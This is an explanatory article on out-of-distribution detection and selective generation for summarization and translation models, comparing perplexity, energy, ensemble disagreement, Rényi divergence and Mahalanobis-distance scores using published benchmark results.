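# Out-of-distribution detection and selective generation in conditional language models

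## What problem do out-of-distribution detection and selective generation solve?

A conditional language model writes one text in response to another, for example a summary of an article or a French translation of an English sentence. Developers train it on pairs of inputs and outputs, and it tends to do well on new inputs that resemble the training inputs, but users also send it inputs that don't. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising an input that is unlike the training data. Selective generation means showing the model's output only when its predicted quality is high enough, and otherwise abstaining, which means showing nothing.

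Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, reported a failure that explains the interest in both techniques. They fine-tuned a general summarizer (trained it further on one task) with BBC news articles and their summaries, then ran it on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For some of these, the entire summary was "All images are copyrighted." One such article was about a man in Kansas City who fled the police and jumped into a creek, and another was about a man in Dorset who found a skull-shaped crisp in his packet. Human raters gave both summaries the lowest possible score.

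Both articles are plain English news that a regular reader of the BBC's website would have no trouble understanding. The copyright line is also grammatical, so it would pass a fluency check.

### How the text gets written, and how it goes wrong

A conditional language model produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Write x for the input and y for an output of T tokens. The model assigns the output a probability

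p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x), for t = 1 to T.

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the input and the tokens before it. If a three-word headline has factors of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.36. Each step is a classification problem whose classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, and the chosen token becomes part of the context for the next step.

Much of the trouble comes from that last detail. Suppose each token independently has a 0.99 probability of being acceptable, and one bad token spoils the text. A 25-token summary would then be free of bad tokens 78% of the time, and a 100-token summary only 37% of the time. If unfamiliar input lowers the per-token probability to 0.95, the figure for the 25-token summary falls to 28%. These numbers are only illustrative, since a real summary can still be good with an awkward word in it, and real errors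 are not independent.

The independence assumption is probably too optimistic. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then fed them one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, a model would have an even chance of reaching turn 69 without an error. The best model tested, with 32 billion parameters, fell below even odds within 15 turns. Part of the decline came from the growing length of the context. To isolate the rest, the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, and accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that write out long reasoning before they answer were largely immune. Keeping a running total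 is very different from writing a summary, so the experiment is better evidence that errors lead to more errors than of how large that effect is in summaries.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English translation model on medical text and tested it on legal, IT and religious texts and on film subtitles. Native German speakers judged 33–35% of these translations to be hallucinations, meaning fluent or partly fluent English unrelated to the source, compared with 1–2% on medical text. The model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it." It translated a Koranic verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", a phrase typical of medicine leaflets. As with the copyright notice, the output was a stock phrase rather than a response to the input.

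Wang and Sennrich traced part of this to exposure bias. During standard training, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of a human reference, but in use it predicts from its own earlier tokens. The researchers compared the probabilities that the translation model gave to correct translations and to random sentences of the same length from the medical test set. With out-of-domain input, the correct translations were clearly more probable only over the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable, so the later steps do little to lower the probability of a translation that starts wrong.

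A training method that avoids exposure bias cut the hallucination rate from 33% to 26% in the stronger system tested, but most of the hallucinations remained. Other researchers had already argued that the literature overstates the role of error propagation. Error propagation probably explains some of the harm from unfamiliar input, but much of it seems to have other causes.

A conditional language model can also fail in many more ways than a classifier. A classifier that sorts images into ten categories can give nine wrong answers for each image. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size Wang and Sennrich used, a language model has roughly 10⁹⁰ possible outputs of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish that nobody would believe, but a great many are fluent and wrong, and those are the dangerous ones. There is also no single right answer to compare an output against, since an article has many decent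 summaries. Outputs therefore have to be graded by quality rather than marked correct or incorrect, and somebody has to decide how to measure that quality.

### Unfamiliar input, poor output, and the decision to abstain

Whether the input is unlike the training data, whether the output is good, and whether the user should see it are three separate questions. With the copyright notices, the input was unfamiliar, the output was useless, and the system should have withheld it. But another article from the same CNN and Daily Mail collection, about a Scottish football manager planning his transfer targets, got a summary that raters scored four out of five, despite the same shift in publisher. Familiar input doesn't guarantee a good summary. On BBC articles, the kind the summarizer was trained on, the average rating was only about 3.5 out of 5.

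*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction precise for image classifiers by defining a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its prediction matches the truth. Scope depends on the particular model, so retraining can change it even when the data stay the same, whereas whether an input came from the training distribution depends only on the data.

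They then tested how much a perfect OOD detector would help, which they could simulate because they knew which dataset each image came from. Across 27 shifted datasets and two network designs, rejecting every OOD image still let many errors through. Even on images of objects from categories absent in training, where the perfect detector did best, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. When the shift was a change in brightness, blur or pixelation, it did worse and also rejected many correct predictions.

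Summarization resembles the brightness case more than the new-category case, because a summarizer can in principle write a good summary of any text, however odd, whereas a network trained only on cats and dogs cannot label a frog correctly. A rule that rejects all unfamiliar input would therefore discard some good summaries. The new-category experiments cannot measure this loss because they include no unfamiliar inputs that the network could get right.

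It is also hard to say exactly when an input is "unlike" the training data. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which an input x is OOD if its probability density under the training distribution falls below some small threshold ε. Nobody knows that density for real text, so in practice researchers label a whole dataset as in-domain or OOD according to its source. This is workable but crude, because inputs can differ from the training data by degrees. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, with no obvious point at which to start calling the images OOD.

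Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, raise a harder objection. They argue that some detectors built on a trained classifier measure whether its internal features look unusual, and others measure how uncertain its label is, but neither kind measures whether an input comes from another distribution. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and a standard feature-based detector did barely better than chance. Their argument concerns classifiers, but a summarizer starts from much broader training and may well represent more about a text than its task requires, so experiments are needed to show how far the objection applies.

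In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They distinguish three kinds of check: whether conditions fall within those the designers specified, whether the data resembles the training data, and whether the model is behaving abnormally. For text, a developer might specify "English news articles". A chat log would fall outside that specification, while a CNN article would meet it but still differ from everything in a BBC training set.

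Whether to show the output is a separate question because it depends on the consequences of an error. A rough translation may be good enough for someone browsing a forum but unacceptable on a medicine label. The idea of letting a system decline comes from classification, where it is called selective prediction. Ren and colleagues trace it to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, in which a machine could reject a character it was likely to misread. A selective classifier has two parts, one that predicts a label and one that determines whether to release it. Researchers evaluate it by plotting accuracy on the released predictions against the share rejected.

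Selective generation applies this idea to text, using graded quality in place of accuracy. The system scores each output's predicted quality and withholds those with the worst scores. The share withheld is the abstention rate, and the share shown is the coverage. A quality-abstention curve plots the average quality of the outputs still shown as the abstention rate rises. Ren and colleagues note that abstaining in a product might mean hiding the text or turning off the summary feature.

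If five translations have true qualities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, their average is 0.60. Withholding the two worst raises the average of the rest to 0.80, at a coverage of 60%. But a system that predicts quality poorly might withhold the translations with qualities of 0.9 and 0.4. The remaining three then average 0.57, so users get fewer translations, with a lower average quality, than if the system had shown all five.

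### Embeddings and two measures of detection

A detector needs a number to work with. The obvious candidate is the model's own confidence in its output, which turns out to be a poor guide to unfamiliar input. Ren and colleagues turned to embeddings instead. As a Transformer (the standard neural network design for text) processes a sequence, it computes a vector of activations for every token. Their models had two halves, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. They averaged the encoder's final-layer vectors over the L tokens of the input to get one input embedding,

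z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L,

and averaged the decoder's final-layer vectors over the output tokens in the same way to get an output embedding. A whole article thus becomes one point in a space of several hundred dimensions or more. If the point lies far from where the training articles lie, the input is suspect. The model computes these vectors anyway, so the extra cost is very small.

Each method produces an OOD score, a number that should be higher for less familiar text. Two measures of how well such a score works are common in this literature, and a made-up example shows how they differ. Suppose twenty in-domain articles have scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five OOD articles have scores of 12.5, 18.5, 21, 25 and 30.

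AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD example scores higher than a randomly chosen in-domain one. The five OOD articles and 20 in-domain articles form 100 pairs. The OOD article at 12.5 scores higher than 12 of the in-domain articles, the one at 18.5 scores higher than 18, and the other three score higher than all 20. The OOD article therefore scores higher in 90 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. An AUROC of 1.0 means the score separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Below 0.5, in-domain articles tend to score higher than OOD ones.

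FPR95 comes from fixing one threshold. Set it so that the system accepts 95% of in-domain examples, which here means accepting the nineteen articles with scores up to 19. Two of the five OOD articles, at 12.5 and 18.5, also get in. FPR95 is therefore 40%, and lower is better. (The name stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positives", and "positive" in it means in-domain. Ren and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class when they compute AUROC, which can confuse anyone who reads the papers side by side.)

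A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 can still let in two out of five bad inputs. Hofmann and colleagues found a similar result on real data when they tested a standard embedding-based detector on articles from a range of American-style news publications. Its AUROC was 86%, but its FPR95 was 64%. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no product would use. Neither metric measures output quality, because the only labels used to compute them are the names of the datasets.

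### The test bed

Much of the evidence comes from one pair of models and a fixed set of datasets that Ren and colleagues assembled. For summarization, they fine-tuned PEGASUS-large, a model designed for that task, on XSum, a collection of BBC articles that typically come with single-sentence summaries. They treated other news as near shift and informal writing as far shift, and checked this grouping by counting shared n-grams, or runs of one to four consecutive words. Each overlap figure below is the number of n-grams two datasets share divided by the number found in either, averaged over the four lengths. Three people rated each of 100 summaries per dataset from 1 to 5, and the researchers divided the median rating by five.

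| Summarization dataset | Contents | Role | Overlap with XSum training data | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | BBC news | in-domain | 7.3% | 0.698 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | news | near shift | 6.2% | 0.624 |
| Newsroom | news from 38 publications | near shift | 5.3% | not rated |
| Reddit TIFU | informal personal stories | far shift | 2.8% | 0.450 |
| ForumSum | forum conversations | far shift | 2.7% | not rated |
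| SAMSum | casual chat dialogues | far shift | 1.2% | 0.376 |

The translation model was a base-size Transformer trained on English-French sentence pairs from WMT15, the 2015 edition of an annual machine translation competition. The test data include three other WMT sets of news and news discussion, five subject areas from the OPUS collection of translated texts, and MTNT, a set of noisy Reddit comments. Single sentences vary less than documents, and Ren and colleagues did not sort these sets neatly into near and far. Overlap here means the share of a test set's distinct n-grams that also occur in the in-domain data, so the figures are not comparable with those for summarization. BLEURT is a score, normally between 0 and 1, from a model that rates a translation's quality by comparing it with a human reference.

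| Translation test set | Overlap with training data | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| WMT15 held-out data (in-domain) | 8.3% | 0.674 |
| newstest2014 | 4.9% | 0.731 |
| newsdiscussdev2015 | 5.1% | 0.664 |
| newsdiscusstest2015 | 4.6% | 0.671 |
| OPUS law | 7.7% | 0.781 |
| OPUS medical | 4.3% | 0.643 |
| OPUS IT | 4.0% | 0.588 |
| OPUS subtitles | 2.8% | 0.552 |
| OPUS Koran | 2.8% | 0.491 |
| MTNT | 2.5% | 0.565 |

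The law set counts as OOD because it comes from a different collection, but its vocabulary is close to the training data, and the model translated it better than held-out in-distribution sentences. A detector that classifies legal text as in-distribution scores lower on this benchmark, even though that is arguably the right decision.

Later work reuses the test bed with small changes. Hofmann and colleagues kept the fine-tuned PEGASUS design but dropped ForumSum because it had been retracted, and they left MTNT out of their translation tests. They also trained their own translation model for 100,000 steps, compared with two million for Ren and colleagues, so the two papers' scores on the same translation test set come from different models.

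PEGASUS-large has a little under 600 million parameters and a base Transformer has fewer than 100 million, which is small by 2026 standards. The smallest models in the running-total experiment had 4 billion. PEGASUS-large and the base Transformer are also narrow, which makes OOD detection easier to study. For example, a summarizer fine-tuned only on BBC articles has a domain that is easy to identify. For a large language model, it is unclear what counts as out of distribution, because the training data is often secret and covers an enormous range of text, and training has several phases. Hofmann and colleagues leave large language models to future work partly for this reason.

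## Why is a model's own confidence a poor sign of unfamiliar input?

A conditional language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so the cheapest possible detector would treat low probabilities as a sign of unfamiliar input. The usual way to sum up those probabilities over a whole text is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) ), for t = 1 to T.

The exponent is the average negative log-probability per token. Without averaging, long texts would always look improbable, because each added token lowers the probability of the whole text. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 10 means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The three-word headline from earlier, with factors of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, has a perplexity of 1.41.

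Perplexity is closely related to the maximum softmax probability, a measure used in classification. A classifier turns its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, and the maximum softmax probability is the largest of these. Researchers have long used a low maximum as a simple warning of unfamiliar input. If a text consists of a single token, and the model picks the most probable one, the text's perplexity is one divided by the maximum softmax probability.

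An OOD input is formally defined by p(x), the probability of the input under the training distribution. Perplexity comes from p(y | x), the probability of an output given the input. A model can therefore assign a very high probability to an output even when the input would almost never occur in training.

The copyright notice shows how this could happen. Suppose the summarizer gives "All" a probability of 0.3 as the first word, and then gives "images", "are", "copyrighted" and the full stop 0.95, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99. The perplexity is 1.30. Suppose it also gives the words of a correct summary, "Police pulled a man from a creek.", probabilities of 0.2, 0.25, 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, with 0.9 for the full stop. That perplexity is 2.07. These probabilities are invented, but the pattern is realistic. An informative summary includes specific details that are hard to predict because each could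 have been different, while the notice is easy to predict after its first word.

### How well token probabilities detect unfamiliar text

Ren and colleagues tested perplexity as an OOD score on the summarization test bed, along with three other scores computed from the same probabilities or logits.

The mean softmax probability score averages the probabilities of the chosen tokens and negates the result, so that a higher score means less familiar input: −(1/T) Σₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x). Because the score doesn't use logarithms, one very improbable token affects it much less than it affects perplexity.

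The energy score uses the logits directly. If f(v) is the logit of token v at some step, the energy at that step is −log Σᵥ exp f(v), and the score is the average over steps. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities. With two possible tokens, logits of 10 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 5 and 0, but the energies are about −10 and −5.

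The remaining score uses Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. If it stays on after training, each run uses a slightly different network. Ren and colleagues generated N outputs this way for each input and averaged their perplexities.

| Score | Generation runs | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
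| Perplexity | 1 | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Mean softmax probability | 1 | 0.343 | 0.616 | 0.877 | 0.715 | 0.826 |
| Energy | 1 | 0.460 | 0.592 | 0.960 | 0.899 | 0.981 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, N = 5 | 5 | 0.496 | 0.768 | 0.970 | 0.937 | 0.944 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, N = 10 | 10 | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.976 | 0.947 | 0.956 |

The figures are AUROCs. The scores are decent on far shifts, and energy is very good on chat dialogues. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are near shifts, none of them does better than chance. Perplexity does worse than chance because the summarizer tended to be more confident in its summaries of CNN articles than in its summaries of the BBC articles it was trained on. A detector would also be most useful on near shifts, since a developer could probably spot a chat log with a much cruder test.

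The first three scores take almost no extra compute, because the model produces the logits anyway. Monte Carlo dropout with N samples multiplies the compute needed for generation by N, and doubling N from 5 to 10 raised the AUROC on CNN/Daily Mail by only 0.001. More samples give a steadier estimate of the average perplexity, but that doesn't help if average perplexity is the wrong thing to measure.

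Perplexity did even worse on translation. Its AUROC was 0.343 on IT text, 0.359 on subtitles, 0.363 on medical text and 0.392 on law, and the best result on any test set was 0.657, on the Koran. The law result is excusable, given how closely that set resembles the training data. The subtitles result is not, because the model's subtitle translations were among its worst. (Perplexity did much better in the 2026 re-run by Hofmann and colleagues.)

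### Why unfamiliar input can produce confident text

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, separated the effect of the input from the effect of the output in an experiment. They trained ten English-to-German translation models from different random starting points and averaged their token probabilities. They then gave this ensemble German sentences instead of English ones, and chose the output themselves rather than letting the ensemble generate it.

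When a German input was paired with its English translation as the output, perplexity separated these pairs from ordinary English-German pairs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.989. The AUROC fell to 0.113 when the output was instead a copy of the German input. The inputs were equally unfamiliar in both cases, but the copied output was easier to predict.

Malinin and Gales found that when the ensemble generated its own output, it tended to copy French and German input token by token, with high confidence. Judged by perplexity, the foreign sentences therefore looked more familiar than English ones. Copied text, like the copyright notice, is easy to continue once it has begun, whatever the input is about.

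The way these models generate text makes their confidence an even poorer sign of unfamiliar input. Malinin and Gales point out that early tokens depend more on the input, and later ones more on the preceding output. Wang and Sennrich's translation model could distinguish correct translations from random sentences only over the first few tokens, which fits this account. Perplexity weights every token equally, so a long, confident continuation can outweigh a few informative early tokens.

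Token probabilities can be a very good sign of unfamiliar input when the input tightly constrains the output, as in speech recognition. Malinin and Gales also trained an ensemble to transcribe audiobooks, and its perplexity detected recordings of meetings with an AUROC of 0.976 and French speech with an AUROC of 0.997. A speech recogniser cannot copy its input, because the input is sound and the output is text. The sound also carries information about the speaker, the room and the language, and there is usually only one correct transcript. The input constrains the output less in translation, and presumably less still in summarization.

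Even models that estimate the probability of the input can rate unfamiliar input as likely. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained image models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. Likelihood depends on an image's surface features, such as how smooth or simple it is, as well as its subject, and simple images can be probable under almost any model of images. Stock phrases and common words could similarly raise the likelihood of unfamiliar text.

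*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a correction. Alongside the main model, train a background model that captures general statistics rather than what is distinctive about the training domain, and score an input by the difference

log p_main(x) − log p_background(x).

Surface features that make an input probable under both models should largely cancel out in the likelihood ratio. In an invented example, a stock notice has an average log-probability per token of −0.3 under both a model of BBC news and a model of general web text, so the difference is zero. A BBC headline has −1.2 under the news model and −2.5 under the general one, a difference of 1.3. Raw likelihood ranks the notice as more typical of BBC news than the headline, and the ratio reverses that order. The method's success depends on the choice of background model, because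 anything that model fails to capture stays in the score. The 2022 study of summarization and translation, which shares three authors with the paper, applies the same idea to embeddings.

### Using disagreement between models

The members of an ensemble all learn from the same data, so they should agree on inputs that the data covers but may differ on others. Malinin and Gales use this to split uncertainty into two parts. Data uncertainty comes from the task itself, such as when a sentence has several good translations. Knowledge uncertainty comes from the model's lack of relevant training.

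The split uses entropy, H[p] = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. For M models with predictions p₁ to p_M and an average prediction p̄,

H[p̄] = (1/M) Σₘ H[pₘ] + knowledge uncertainty.

The left side is the total uncertainty, and the average of the members' own entropies is the data uncertainty. Suppose two models must choose between "bank" and "shore". If each gives both words a probability of one half, the total is 1 bit, all of it data uncertainty. If one model is certain of "bank" and the other of "shore", their averaged prediction is still half and half and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is knowledge uncertainty. The averaged prediction alone therefore cannot distinguish these cases.

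For whole texts nobody can compute these quantities exactly, because the sums run over every possible output. Malinin and Gales estimate them from the few high-probability candidates that the ensemble finds while generating. They also introduce a measure of disagreement suited to this, the reverse mutual information. For a candidate output y of length L, it is

(1/L) · (1/M) Σₘ log( p̄(y | x) / pₘ(y | x) ),

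averaged over the candidates with more weight on the more probable ones. It needs no outputs beyond those the ensemble has already produced. The table gives AUROCs for the English-to-German ensemble, with ordinary English news as the in-domain data.

| Input | Perplexity, top output | Disagreement, top output | Disagreement, five outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of English audiobooks | 0.718 | 0.733 | 0.750 |
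| English news with the tokens shuffled | 0.827 | 0.962 | 0.965 |
| French | 0.185 | 0.709 | 0.796 |
| German | 0.287 | 0.760 | 0.892 |

Measuring disagreement between models corrects most of the errors that copying causes, since ten models can all be confident and still differ in how confident they are. It helps very little on the audiobook transcripts, the closest case in the table to a shift between publishers. On German input, an English-to-French ensemble scored 0.069 using perplexity and still only 0.678 using disagreement over five outputs. Malinin and Gales suggest that copying was strong enough there to distort even the knowledge uncertainty, and they conclude that developers need to eliminate copying itself.

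Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, measured disagreement between translated texts rather than between probabilities. They left dropout on, translated each sentence up to ten times, and compared every pair of translations with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many word sequences two texts share. Their uncertainty measure, BLEUVar, adds up (1 − BLEU)² over all the pairs. They trained a model on 4.6 million German-English sentence pairs, then tested it on a mix of 3,000 Dutch and 3,000 German sentences. Dutch shares a lot of vocabulary with German, so the individual tokens looked plausible. In a histogram, BLEUVar clearly separated the two languages, while the ordinary probability scores left them overlapping. For one Dutch sentence about debtor countries, the sampled translations degenerated into repeated fragments such as "rivalrivalrival" and "bankrbankrbankr", and the fragments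 differed from one translation to the next.

That success depended on the translations going wrong in different ways. When Malinin and Gales applied the same measure to their ensemble, it reached 0.808 on shuffled English but only 0.468 on French. If every model copies the French sentence, the identical outputs count as agreement. Comparing the models' probabilities still picks up small differences that don't appear in the finished texts.

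This work also changes how to read the dropout rows in Ren and colleagues' results. They averaged perplexities over the dropout runs and did not measure how much the runs disagreed, so their figures show that averaging confidence fails on CNN articles. The figures do not show how BLEUVar or reverse mutual information would have done on the same summaries. Ren and colleagues also reject dropout because N runs make generation take N times as long, which they consider infeasible in practice.

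### The effect of output length

Uncertainty scores for text can also reflect the length of the output as well as unfamiliar input. Xiao and colleagues argued that BLEUVar is not correlated with length. Their German averages support this, since uncertainty is lowest for sentences of 21 to 50 words and higher for both shorter and longer ones. But their Dutch averages rise with length at every step, from 4,772 for the shortest outputs to 7,043 for the longest. Length still cannot explain the separation between the languages, because even the shortest Dutch outputs score well above the longest German ones, which average 2,794.

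Dividing by length is the standard remedy, and it usually helps. In Malinin and Gales's tests, omitting it lowered the AUROC of total uncertainty over five outputs from 0.741 to 0.555 on audiobook transcripts and from 0.827 to 0.687 on shuffled English, but raised it from 0.217 to 0.509 on French input. Malinin and Gales suggest the likely reason is that a longer copied sentence has more chances to contain a token that the models fail to copy. The models disagree sharply at that token, and averaging over the whole sentence hides the disagreement.

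Averaging uncertainty over an output doesn't remove every effect of its length. In *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023) tested English-to-German models on medical text, Reddit comments and specialised Wikipedia articles about Kyoto. On the Kyoto articles, total uncertainty from an ensemble of five had an AUROC of 0.301, no better than the 0.306 of a single model. Their partial explanation is that the models grow more confident as an output goes on, so long outputs have low average uncertainty, and the unfamiliar datasets may contain longer sentences.

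They could test this with a single "student" model, trained to reproduce the ensemble's logits and the spread between its members, which it represented with a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with heavy tails. The student's total uncertainty showed almost no correlation with length. Its AUROC on medical text was 0.651, compared with 0.480 for the ensemble, but on the Kyoto articles it was only 0.378. The student's estimate of knowledge uncertainty did better on those articles, but at 0.488 it was still just below chance. Length probably accounts for some of the failure, but removing the correlation did not produce a detector that worked on every dataset. The student does take less computation to run than the ensemble, since it needs one pass through one model of 78 million parameters instead of five models with 305 million in total.

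### Comparing whole distributions

Perplexity depends only on the probability of the chosen token at each step, not on how the model spread the remaining probability. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) introduces a detector that uses the entire next-token distribution. It doesn't need the model's internal activations, so it could work with a model available only through an API, if the API returns full probabilities.

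The simpler version compares each distribution with a uniform one, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, and averages the result over the output. Darrin and colleagues tried two ways of comparing distributions p and q. One is the Rényi divergence,

D_α(p‖q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σᵢ pᵢ^α qᵢ^(1−α),

where a small α gives more weight to improbable tokens. As α approaches 1, it becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The other is the Fisher-Rao distance,

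FR(p, q) = (2/π) · arccos Σᵢ √(pᵢ qᵢ).

With a vocabulary of four tokens, the distributions (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) both give the first token a probability of 0.7, so perplexity is the same for both when that token is chosen. But their Fisher-Rao distances from the uniform distribution are different, at 0.30 and 0.51 respectively.

A distribution far from uniform is peaked, so a high score under this formula means the model is confident. Yet Darrin and colleagues describe the score as the model's average uncertainty and classify high scores as OOD. Taken literally, the formula flags overconfidence, which would make sense for copied text, such as the Catalan sentence in one of their examples that a Spanish-to-English model returned unchanged.

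The second version compares the output with examples of normal behaviour instead of the uniform distribution. It averages the next-token distributions over an output into a single distribution, and does the same in advance for a set of training inputs. The score is the divergence between the output's distribution and the closest training distribution. In tests on dialogue, using more than about 1,200 training examples made little difference. Small values of α worked best, which suggests that the improbable tokens carry information about the input that the chosen token lacks.

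Darrin and colleagues tested both versions on translation models that received a closely related language, such as Catalan in place of Spanish, or text from another subject area. They also tested a customer-service dialogue model on other kinds of conversation. These are the AUROCs:

| Score | Related language | Subject area | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Mean softmax probability | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
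| Energy | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Rényi divergence from uniform | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Rényi divergence from closest reference | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The better Rényi version in each column beats every score above it. The share of unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted also fell, from 79% with perplexity to 25% for related languages, and from 95% to 52% for dialogue, which is still not much protection. The uniform version takes about 2 milliseconds per input and the reference version about 90, both far less than an ensemble takes.

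Perplexity takes only one number from each step and thus misses much of the useful information in a model's output probabilities. How much useful information those probabilities contain seems to depend on the model. Darrin and colleagues also tested BLOOMZ, a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions, on German, a language absent from its intended training data. The uniform Rényi score had an AUROC of only 0.58. The reference version reached 0.71 but still accepted 80% of the German sentences.

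## How can a model's internal representations reveal unfamiliar input?

A model can assign high probability to a stock phrase whatever article it follows, so Ren and colleagues use embeddings rather than probability to detect unfamiliar input. They measure how far a text's embedding lies from those of the training texts, then correct that distance using a second, much broader set of texts.

### Distance from the training data

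The method starts from the two averages described earlier, an input embedding z from the encoder's final layer and an output embedding w from the decoder's. In the translation model, each is a list of 512 numbers. The next step is to run the training texts through the model, collect their embeddings, and fit a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. Its mean μ is the centre of the cloud of training embeddings, and its covariance matrix S records how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. For N training embeddings,

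μ = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ and S = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

The Mahalanobis distance (MD) of a new embedding is then

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ).

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, computing the Mahalanobis distance (MD) means dividing each coordinate's gap from the mean by that coordinate's standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. A gap of 2 adds 4 to the total where the standard deviation is 1, but 0.04 where it is 10. Statisticians usually reserve the name for the square root of this total. The average MD over the training set equals the number of dimensions, so even an ordinary text has a large MD when there are many dimensions. An MD of 500 would be unremarkable in the translation model.

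The Mahalanobis distance (MD) score comes from image classification. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Lee, Lee and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the embeddings of each class of training images, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes, and scored a new image by its MD to the nearest class. They justified this by noting that if the embeddings have this shape, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form that classifiers use. Other shapes also lead to softmax probabilities, so this makes the Gaussian assumption plausible but does not prove it. As further support, they showed that assigning each image to the class with the smallest MD was about as accurate as using the classifier itself.

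They trained a network on small photographs of animals and vehicles and tested it on images of house numbers. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, MD alone detected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the maximum softmax probability. MD detected 96.4% when they also added a small, calculated perturbation to each test image and combined distances from several layers of the network. Ren and colleagues use neither technique, so the best early results for MD on images don't show how well their version for text works.

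*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) applied MD to Transformers fine-tuned to classify requests to a dialogue system. Fine-tuning grouped the representations of each request type into a tight cluster far from the others, which made most unfamiliar requests easy to detect. The detector still made errors on unfamiliar requests that were close in meaning to a known type. For example, it wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message" because the training data included requests to send text messages.

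Articles and translations don't come with class labels, so Ren and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to all the training inputs and another to all the training outputs, instead of one to each class. A single Gaussian is a weak starting point for detecting inputs that differ only slightly from the training data. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) tried to separate two similar collections of photographs with different categories. The AUROC was 0.75 with one Gaussian per class but 0.53 with a single Gaussian for all classes.

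### Why subtract a second distance?

A simulation in the same 2021 paper shows a weakness that MD has even with one Gaussian per class. Ren, Fort and colleagues generated inputs with 1,024 coordinates. Two training classes had means of −1 and 1 in the first coordinate, and the OOD inputs had means of −3 and 3. The other 1,023 coordinates had the same distribution for every input. The standard deviation was 0.25 throughout, so each OOD mean was eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean.

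The first coordinate alone separated the two groups well, yet MD had an AUROC of only 0.83. Being eight standard deviations away on that coordinate adds about 64 to an OOD input's MD, but the uninformative coordinates add about 1,023 to every input's MD, with a standard deviation of about 45. An ordinary input can therefore easily have a larger MD than an OOD one by chance.

Real embeddings from an image classifier showed a similar pattern. The 120 directions with the widest spread distinguished familiar from unfamiliar photographs, while the rest added similar amounts to both groups' distances. Keeping only the directions with the widest spread helped, but it required choosing how many to keep.

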